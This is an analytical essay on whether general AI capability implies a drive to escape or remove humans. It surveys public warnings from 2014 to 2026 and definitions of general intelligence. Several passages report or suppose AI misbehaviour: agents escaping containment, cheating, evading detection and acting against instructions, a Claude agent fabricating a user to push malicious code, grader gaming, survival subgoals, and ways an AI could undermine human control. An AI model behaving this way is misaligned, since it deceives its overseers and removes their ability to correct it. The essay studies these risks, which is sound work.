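# Does broad AI capability imply a drive to dispense with humans?

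## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A chess engine only takes a position on the board, searches possible continuations and returns a move. The strongest engines have beaten the best human players for about two decades, yet hardly anyone worries about them. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, connected to the right tools, can write and run code, send messages, spend money and hand parts of a job to other programs. Many prominent people have warned that these broader systems may come to want to dispense with humans. Critics answer that a system can be able to do many things without wanting anything.

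People fear the assistant more than the chess engine partly because it can make payments and run commands on a server, while the engine can only output moves. The assistant's plans can also involve more of the world. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess robot would resist shutdown. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, replied that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so more computing power would make it better at chess but give it no reason to step outside the game. A general assistant can process information about off-switches, passwords and managers, so it could produce a plan that involves them. These are differences in capability, and they don't establish that the assistant would have a motive to adopt such a plan, which is the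 point in dispute.

### The terms

Broad capability, or generality, means competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. An assistant that can draft contracts and repair websites has it. A narrow system is built for a single kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives chess as an example. The line between general and narrow systems is not sharp. The report counts some programs that predict the structure of molecules as general-purpose because people can adapt them to several jobs in biology, even though they are not suited to unrelated tasks such as booking flights.

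An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an outcome. An assistant that answers a question about fares to Lisbon is hardly an agent, but it becomes one if you ask it to get you there by Thursday for under 400 euros and let it search, pay and check the confirmation. A system can have agency without broad capability, as a chess engine does when it pursues checkmate and can do nothing else. It can also have broad capability with little agency, since a model that only answers questions may cover many subjects but do little to pursue an outcome.

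A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot should try to stay switched on, because it can't play chess once it is off. Playing good chess is its final goal, and staying on is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal.

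"Drive" here means a stable tendency to pursue something across many situations, whether or not the model feels anything. For example, a model that worked to keep itself running in coding jobs, customer service and games would have a drive to stay on, but doing so once in a contrived test would not be enough to show one.

A disposition is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but refuse nearly every request for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "propensity" for disposition, and treats it as one of three conditions that would all have to hold before AI systems came to operate outside anyone's control. The systems would need sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity, for instance with permission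 to run code or start financial transactions. An argument that shows only that AI is broadly capable therefore establishes just one of the three conditions.

Human control is people's ability to correct, redirect or shut down a system. For example, an engineer has control of an agent if she can stop it midway through deleting files and it stays stopped. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most discussions of losing control never define what people would lose. They define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if AI disrupted the food supply. The narrower definition fits the question about drives better because it concerns what a system does when people try to stop it.

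### How developers make current models

The core of a general assistant is a large language model, a neural network made of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. Developers first train it on text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next would have been more probable. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this autoregressive training. It runs over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage does not reward the model for affecting the world, but it gives the model much of its breadth, because predicting what a chemist or a lawyer wrote next requires much of what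 that person knew.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person who compares two answers, another model, or a program that checks whether code works. Developers repeat this across many kinds of task, then turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools. According to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), the computing power used for reinforcement learning is growing rapidly, and the method can strengthen or suppress traits that the reward does not target. The dispute about goals so often returns to this stage because developers choose what to score but do not directly choose the dispositions the model develops as its score improves.

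### Three ways of dispensing with humans

The phrase "dispensing with humans" covers three different outcomes. People may be *replaced*, as when a bank lets a model approve loans and lays off its loan officers. Their control may be *overridden*, as when a system disables its monitor or copies itself to another machine before a shutdown. Or people may be *removed*, which means killed or physically driven out. None of these implies the others. The bank's model could take over every loan officer's job and still shut down when told to, and a system could defeat the controls on one server without putting anyone out of work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes extinction from the permanent disempowerment of people who survive. Humans might stay numerous and prosperous but lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and the loss would count as permanent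 only if they had no realistic way to regain that influence.

AI could replace humans without having any drive to do so, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could still end badly. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, which is usually explained by the open influence people have through voting and choosing what to buy. The paper adds a less visible reason, that these institutions depend on human labour and thought. A government, for example, needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse. If AI does the work, institutions lose that reason to serve people. Voting and consumer choice also weaken, because citizens whose work nobody needs have less to bargain with. The loss of human influence can also spread from one institution to another, as when firms that have grown rich on automation lobby for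 laws that favour more of it.

Each decision along this path may make sense for the person who makes it, because a firm that does not automate may lose its customers to one that does. The drift could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked. *Gradual disempowerment*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and studies large-scale risks, likewise concludes that people could lose power even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

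*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines everyday use of AI assistants, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI rather than with AI alone. If such teams outcompete people because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift from what people care about even while humans nominally still do it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the slow loss of human power. This is a fair objection to treating the scenario as a forecast, because the argument requires AI to replace most human labour, and workers who can't yet be replaced keep some leverage. The objection doesn't affect the narrower point that humans could become powerless without any machine being motivated to bring that about.

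So job losses are not evidence of a drive to dispense with humans, and proof that AI systems have no drives would not much reassure someone worried about being replaced. The two problems can still be connected, because organisations that delegate more decisions to AI systems also give them more permissions. A misaligned system (one whose goals or behaviour the people responsible did not intend and would not want) would need those permissions to override the people responsible.

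### The claim in four steps

With replacement set aside, what remains is a claim about override and removal. It has four steps.

1. Breadth brings the pursuit of goals. A system competent at enough kinds of task will be, or will become, an agent that pursues outcomes.
2. Most goals give a reason to escape human control, because people who can redirect or shut down a system can keep it from reaching them.
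3. A capable system would act on that reason.
4. It would go far enough to leave people powerless.

A person can accept any of these without accepting the next. An assistant whose goal is to finish a report has a reason of a sort to prevent a shutdown before the report is done. An employee with a deadline has the same sort of reason to lock the manager out of the office, but employees almost never do this, because other things they care about outweigh the deadline. So the step from having a reason to acting on it needs its own argument. The last step needs one too, because avoiding one shutdown is much less than taking power, if power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. How much power a system could gain depends on human defences as well as on the system.

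"Powerless" is ambiguous. Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, describes three ways AI could disempower people: it might actively exercise power over them, undermine their ability to obtain desirable things, or play the key role in settling humanity's future. Only the first plainly requires a system that acts against people.

The evidence needed for each step also depends on the verb that joins it to the next. If broad capability *implies* a drive to escape control, then every broadly capable system must have one, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. If it *makes* such a drive *likely*, one counterexample does not refute the claim, and the relevant evidence is how often the drive occurs in the kinds of system that developers actually build. If it only makes the drive *possible*, one genuine case is enough to prove the claim. That case would justify taking precautions,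 but it would not show how likely the drive is in other systems.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out a close relative of the four steps and words it throughout in terms of likelihood: a given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, its goals will probably be bad for people, and the future will then very likely be bad. She also offers a case that shows why the wording matters. A player whose main concern is to win the game now on the board, with the clock running, would be foolish to go off and gather resources for better chess later. Some goals, then, give no reason to accumulate power, which is trouble for "implies" and much less trouble for "makes likely". (Even this player has a reason to stop anyone from clearing away the board, though only until the clock runs out.)

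The probability that all four steps hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each step has, for illustration, a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones hold, the probability of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. At 0.5 a step, it is about 0.06. A critic can therefore find every step fairly plausible and still think the conclusion is probably false. A defender who concedes most of the critic's doubts can still regard a six per cent chance of permanently losing control as intolerable.

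Nobody has measured these probabilities, and Grace makes this point about goal-directedness in particular. We have no figures for how strongly AI systems are pushed towards pursuing goals, or for how much goal pursuit a disaster would require, so naming a pressure does not show that it is strong enough to lead to disaster. Much of the public argument ignores this gap. A critic points to the enormous number of conversations in which an assistant simply did as it was told, which counts against "implies". A defender cites a laboratory test in which a model disabled its overseer, which supports "makes possible". Both can be right without establishing how likely the outcome is.

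## What prominent people have warned

Between 2014 and 2016 a physicist, three technology entrepreneurs and a sitting US president spoke publicly about where AI might lead. In the autumn of 2026 three of the field's leading researchers gave blunter warnings. Hardly any of the eight blamed broad capability itself. Most of the early speakers also didn't explain why a machine would act against people, which the four steps have to do.

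### 2014 to 2016

On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, spoke at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that, in answer to an audience question, he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat". In a longer extract published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In the stories he had in mind, a man with a pentagram and holy water wrongly believes he can control the demon. Musk wanted regulators to oversee AI, perhaps internationally. His comparison illustrates overconfidence, but a demon is malevolent from the start, so it leaves unexplained the motive that the first three steps are meant to explain. Musk also did not mention breadth of capability.

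Less than six weeks later, the BBC asked Stephen Hawking about the new software that helped him to speak, which used a basic form of AI. He answered that "full artificial intelligence" could "spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He argued that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete and "would be superseded". "Full" suggests breadth, since Hawking was contrasting the useful but primitive systems of the day with something that could match or surpass a person. But the danger in his account comes from the speed of self-improvement. He did not say what the machine would want, and it could outcompete humans without wanting to be rid of them, just as grey squirrels displaced red squirrels over most of England without wanting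 to be rid of them.

Hawking repeated the warning in 2017 with a different reason. In a WIRED interview quoted in Galeon's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity*, he argued that people already design computer viruses, so "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself". In this version, a person builds in the tendency to spread. The system does not have to arrive at the motive by itself, so neither of the first two steps is needed.

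In January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reprints his answer, in which he put himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and described two stages. First, machines that are not superintelligent will "do a lot of jobs for us", which should be good if people manage it well. A few decades later, the intelligence becomes "strong enough to be a concern". Gates agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. He tied his concern to the strength of the intelligence rather than to the number of jobs machines can do. This doesn't quite settle his view of generality, since a large collection of narrow machines could also do many jobs. He offered no mechanism and asserted none of the four steps.

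Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, came closest to claiming that breadth leads machines to dispense with people. He told the Australian Financial Review in March 2015 that if we build devices "to take care of everything for us", they will eventually think faster than we do, and "they'll get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently" (quoted in ITPro's *Wozniak*). His prediction combines breadth and speed with an instrumental reason, which is that slow people make a company less efficient. He was in effect asserting the second and third steps. Whether he also asserted the fourth depends on what he meant by "get rid of", because a company that gets rid of slow staff normally just dismisses them. If he meant that, he was predicting replacement, and the motive could be the shareholders' as easily as the machines'.

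Wozniak had long dismissed the idea that machines might overtake people within decades, as noted by the Future of Life Institute (2015), a think tank concerned with risks from advanced technology. He then came to expect a machine takeover and dread it, but by June he still expected it without the dread. He told a conference that the thought of machines in charge had become comforting, since they would probably treat people much as people treat dogs, according to Fortune (2015).

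Barack Obama's concerns were more immediate. He guest-edited an issue of WIRED and discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, in an interview the magazine published online on 12 October 2016 (MIT News). *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships* (Madanapalle, 2016) reports that Obama distinguished the specialised AI already in use from general AI that might come later. He thought general AI was worth thinking about, partly because it raises questions about choice and free will that also bear on specialised systems. But the harms he listed, according to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, were lost jobs, wider inequality and lower wages, though he also hoped for enormous prosperity. These harms are all forms or consequences of replacing people, and a narrow system can cause them.

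### The warnings of 2026

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks. In an interview with The Atlantic on 24 September 2026, he warned that even with no bad actor involved, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (reported in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). One such subgoal, or instrumental goal, that worries Hinton is the system's own survival. He added that a system much smarter than us will, much of the time, take control away from us because "that's the way to get stuff done".

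Hinton took the first step, that AI systems have goals, as given because people supply the goals. He said the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He argued for the second through fourth steps, saying that a much smarter system will often override people, but only that it may want to remove them. He did not treat intelligence as purely a danger. In his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide, a moderately intelligent system decides to eliminate people, while a really smart one sees that nobody meant that.

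In Toronto that November, Hinton admitted that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes his present view that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Critics of the warnings start from almost the same premise, that ability and motivation are separate. They conclude that a capable machine need not be hostile, while Hinton concludes that nobody can count on its being friendly. Both conclusions follow, but neither establishes how often capable systems will be friendly or hostile.

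His newest statement is more conditional than the headlines around it, since he presents a superintelligent system's ability to get rid of us as certain, but not its desire to. Asked whether AI might exterminate mankind, he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance of that". He said such a system would have many ways to get rid of us "if it wanted to", and that the trouble would come if it saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted.

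Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, based his argument in September on events that had already happened. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) called that year's cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two days later, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". Later that month, he told the UN Security Council that the agents had acted "against instructions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). These are reports that the third step has occurred on a small scale.

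In a Korea Times interview, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio identified autonomous agents as the central threat and called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. A year earlier he had put more stress on survival, warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could bring human extinction closer, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. The title of his CBS News interview of 24 November 2026, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, comes from a remark about the people building AI rather than about any motive in the machines.

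Paul Christiano has given the most exact warning. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers as the score, and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. On 9 November 2026, opening a lecture series that Hinton hosts in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition explicitly states the fourth step. It doesn't require that many people die, though Christiano thought that reasonably likely. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

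A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. A steady 10% a year would give about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), while a coin flip over three years would require about 21% a year. The estimates are still roughly consistent, because the coin flip assumes full speed, the 10% allows for a slowdown, and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

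He also gave roughly a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, developers will have superintelligence within a year, meaning systems much better than humans at almost everything. If a takeover within the year would require such a system, his full-speed figure of more than 10% implies a chance of more than 30% *given* superintelligence (0.10 divided by 0.33). So in his forecast, breadth is part of what would make people unable to compete, and it makes a takeover a serious possibility but not a certainty.

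Christiano looked to training for the motive. Field reports his and Hinton's complaint that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. As an example, Christiano cited a Claude agent that invented a fake user to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its malicious code. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covers a later lecture in which he described how a system already trying to undermine human control might do it. It could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other, and the public might be unable to tell whether an AI, a company or a government was to blame. The lecture describes only the means, so a further argument is needed to get from a model that cheats on a test for a higher score to one that would take over a country.

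### How much weight a warning carries

A public warning is good evidence that the speaker is worried, but it is evidence about AI only to the extent that the speaker knows something about AI that the listener does not. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) made this objection in its title. The objection was reasonable at the time, since Hawking's expertise was in physics, but it is weak against Hinton, Bengio and Christiano, who are AI researchers. Expertise does not settle the question, though, because LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has said he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026).

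There were also fewer separate judgements than famous names. Gates cited Musk, and Wozniak cited both Hawking and Musk. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* described Gates, Hawking and Musk as all responding to an initiative by Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. That fits poorly with the occasions for their remarks, which were a question about speech software, one from a conference audience and one on Reddit. Still, Musk gave the institute $10 million, and he and Hawking both served as its advisers. The speakers of 2026 are not fully independent either. Hinton and Christiano share a lecture platform, and all three speakers cite the same year's run of incidents.

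What a speaker stands to gain also affects how much credence a warning deserves. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit developing AI meant to be safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he gave his estimates as a private citizen. Kennedy points out that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while selling its shares, and that investors bought them anyway. A company may profit from making its product sound formidable. A warning deserves more credence when the speaker loses something by making it. Hinton had to concede that an assumption behind his life's work was mistaken, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". This suggests that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

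Putting a number on a warning makes it clearer but not better founded. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at above 10%. His estimate is not directly comparable with Christiano's even odds, which concern takeover, cover three years and assume that developers proceed at full speed. Neither estimate is based on the frequency of past cases, because there are none. Events will not settle the argument soon either. If developers race ahead and no takeover has happened by November 2029, that will not refute a forecast of even odds. Opinions also change, so anyone quoting Bengio should give the date. Fortune found him markedly more optimistic in January 2026, but eight months later he was telling reporters that humanity was losing control.

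Some critics think the warnings mislead people. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, replied to Hawking and Musk in 2015 in the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* He traced their fear to old stories such as *Frankenstein*, and noted that for the past 30 or 40 years, researchers had been predicting that human-like AI was 30 or 40 years away. He thought climate change, autonomous weapons and the effect of automation on work needed attention sooner. His argument that human-like AI is far off now looks much weaker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano pointing to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. But Walsh's complaint about neglected problems does not depend on when human-like AI arrives. He had also signed the same open letter as Hawking and Musk, which called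 for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, so they disagreed more about how urgent the research was than about whether to do it.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less afraid of AI killing everyone than of people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another. That ranking is sensible, but a high risk of misuse doesn't lower the risk of AI takeover. Hinton named both risks in a single interview.

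Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that describing agents as "rogue" treats software as a person, which suits headlines and hides the issues that matter. The same could be said of "want" in Hinton's sentence about subgoals. The criticism is fair, since a reader who pictures resentment or ambition will look for the wrong evidence. But a system that reliably removes obstacles to its task, including people, would be dangerous whether or not "want" is the right word, and Moody himself finds it worrying that agents impersonated a website's human administrator.

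### From competition to training

Between 2014 and 2026, the reasons prominent people gave for fearing AI changed more than the fears themselves. Hawking described a competition between species that the slower one would lose. Wozniak described machines pursuing efficiency, with slow people getting in the way. Hinton generalized this into an argument about subgoals, and Christiano asked what behavior training rewards. The later reasons are easier to act on and to test. If the problem is competition, the only remedy is to keep machines from getting too far ahead. If the problem is subgoals, it might help to build systems whose main goal is human well-being, which Hinton thinks could make a more intelligent system safer. If the problem is how training scores behavior, developers can try to improve the graders, and researchers can train a model under different rewards and see what it does.

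Hinton still argues that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He also believes that AI systems are close to developing their own successors without human help, which is the same process of self-redesign that Hawking warned about earlier.

| Speaker | Year | What was feared | Is breadth the stated cause? | Mechanism offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
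| Elon Musk | 2014 | An existential threat; loss of control | No | None beyond the comparison with a demon |
| Stephen Hawking | 2014 | The end of the human race | Partly: "full" AI that matches or surpasses people | Rapid self-redesign, which slow evolution cannot match |
| Bill Gates | 2015 | Superintelligence, in unspecified ways | No: machines that do many jobs come first and should be positive | None |
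| Steve Wozniak | 2015 | Machines getting rid of slow humans | Yes, together with speed: devices that take care of everything | People make companies less efficient |
| Barack Obama | 2016 | Lost jobs, inequality, lower wages | No: specialised systems are enough | Automation of work |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2026 | AI taking control, and perhaps getting rid of people | No: much greater intelligence, plus goals that people supply | Subgoals such as survival and control |
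| Yoshua Bengio | 2026 | Loss of control over AI agents | No: autonomy | Agents cheating, evading detection and coordinating; in 2025, "preservation goals" |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | AI takeover within three years | Partly: systems much better than people at almost everything | Training that rewards high scores, which models learn to game |

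## What makes a system general, and whether that includes goals

The first of the four steps would need no evidence if "general" already meant "has goals of its own". Hawking's term "full artificial intelligence" and Wozniak's description of devices that take care of everything are too vague for us to tell whether it does, but several researchers have defined generality precisely enough to check.

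### Definitions that measure performance

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Goals are right there in the sentence. The formula they built from it makes clear whose goals these are:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is any world, game or puzzle whose behaviour a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is its performance averaged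 over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

The formula gives breadth a lot of weight. IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, has a high V in one fairly complicated environment and a very low V everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from the environment. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. The payout rule is part of the environment, so if wrong guesses earned the coins instead, a good agent would learn to guess wrong. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent but decided against it because each agent would then have only one goal.

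They concede that the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, since it is always to get reward. This is the closest the definition comes to including a motive, and it isn't trivial, because a system near the top of the scale would behave, in almost every simple environment, as if it wanted only reward. It would also need foresight. In another example, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs. But the measure places no limits on an agent's internal workings, and two agents that behave alike get the same score whatever their motives. The designer of the environment still decides what counts as success.

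Critics have objected to the weights. _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) notes that choosing a suitable reference computer, the one on which the programs run, can make any agent count as optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity used to justify the weights. Other weights would rank agents differently, but the reward would still come from outside the agent.

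Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system skilled at any task they know about in advance by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks they were not prepared for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. He also rejected Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. Human bodies can climb Everest and swim the Channel but are useless on Venus, and he thinks human minds are broad in the same limited way. On this view, generality is a matter of degree and relative to some range of tasks.

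In Chollet's formal version, the system writes a program for each task, and a scoring function that is part of the task rates the program's responses. He assumes that the system aims to write programs that score well, but adds, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal" ("IS" stands for intelligent system). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), likewise concludes that his definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. So although Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure and on what scale, he too puts the standard of success outside the system.

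### Autonomy as a separate scale

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems separately on performance, generality and autonomy. A system's performance is "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The chatbots of the time handled a far wider range of tasks, but less well, and counted only as "Emerging AGI".

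In this scheme, autonomy describes how people and the system divide the work. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, higher levels of AGI unlock new ways of using a system, up to fully autonomous operation, but do not determine which one people choose. For example, two shops might license the same model, and one might let it draft refunds for a clerk to approve while the other lets it issue them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the system can do.

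In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. A system can reach a higher level by mastering more tasks without preferring any task to another.

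The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closest to building goals into the definition of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he takes the letters to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and locates the danger where all three are high. On that reading, AGI may well pursue goals by definition. But he lists planning, agency and self-direction under autonomy, so the goals come from autonomy rather than generality. This explains some of the misunderstanding in the public debate. People who warn about AGI in Aguirre's sense already assume that it has goals, an assumption not shared by listeners who take AGI to mean "good at nearly everything".

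### What a general agent has to know

Even if a definition of generality leaves goals out, competence might still require them. The argument that solving unfamiliar problems already involves pursuing goals needs separate treatment, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at many goals it is *given* must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

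The environment has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of conditions to meet in order, such as reaching the workshop and then the door, and its depth n is the number of conditions. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. The agent takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. In effect, it counts as general if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

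Anyone who can put goals to such an agent can then work out how its world behaves from its choices alone. If an action really leads to a certain state with probability P, the estimate of P will be off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.024 at depth 1,001. So the longer the tasks an agent can manage, the more accurate its model has to be.

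The proof in effect makes the agent place bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with some probability that the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the robot this goal: either press the left button and then succeed at most 60 times in 100 tries, or press the right button and then succeed more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. The experimenter repeats this with other thresholds, and if the robot switches buttons at around 70, the gripper must work about 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter can therefore learn what the robot knows about its gripper from its choices alone.

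Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, to worlds they can only partly see, and to agents competent at far fewer goals. An agent that is good only at bringing about the next state need not have learned any model. The theorem also shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

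The most important point for the first step is that the goal is an input, like a destination typed into a satnav. The agent has to do well whether the experimenter sends it left or right. An agent that always went to its own favourite destination would fail most of the goals and so count as less general. An agent could have a favourite and hide it by complying, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. The theorem concerns only an agent's ability to take on goals that somebody supplies, which is different from having a goal of its own.

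The result is still not very reassuring. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to find good plans for any well-defined objective. A broad system is therefore easy to direct toward a goal, and people can direct it toward the wrong one through a careless instruction or a flawed training signal. Hinton's argument about subgoals requires only that a system pursue a goal, and a system does so while it works on a goal it was given.

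### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument for catastrophe confuses skill at reaching goals with a broader kind of intelligence. In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Together these are supposed to show that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

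Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about losing control, it means *general* intelligence, the ability to do everything human minds do, only better, while in the orthogonality thesis it means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

They think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help, because one of the premises then fails. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, so its goals would no longer be independent of its intelligence. A machine with merely instrumental intelligence might never get out of control. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but doesn't endanger anyone, because it has no access to anything beyond the game.

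Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem now is, and may abandon a battle to win the war. A super-AlphaGo that thought of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent would have looked beyond the board as a general does. It is unclear why such a system would never also think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call the line between the thoughts it is supposed to have and those it is not "arbitrary".

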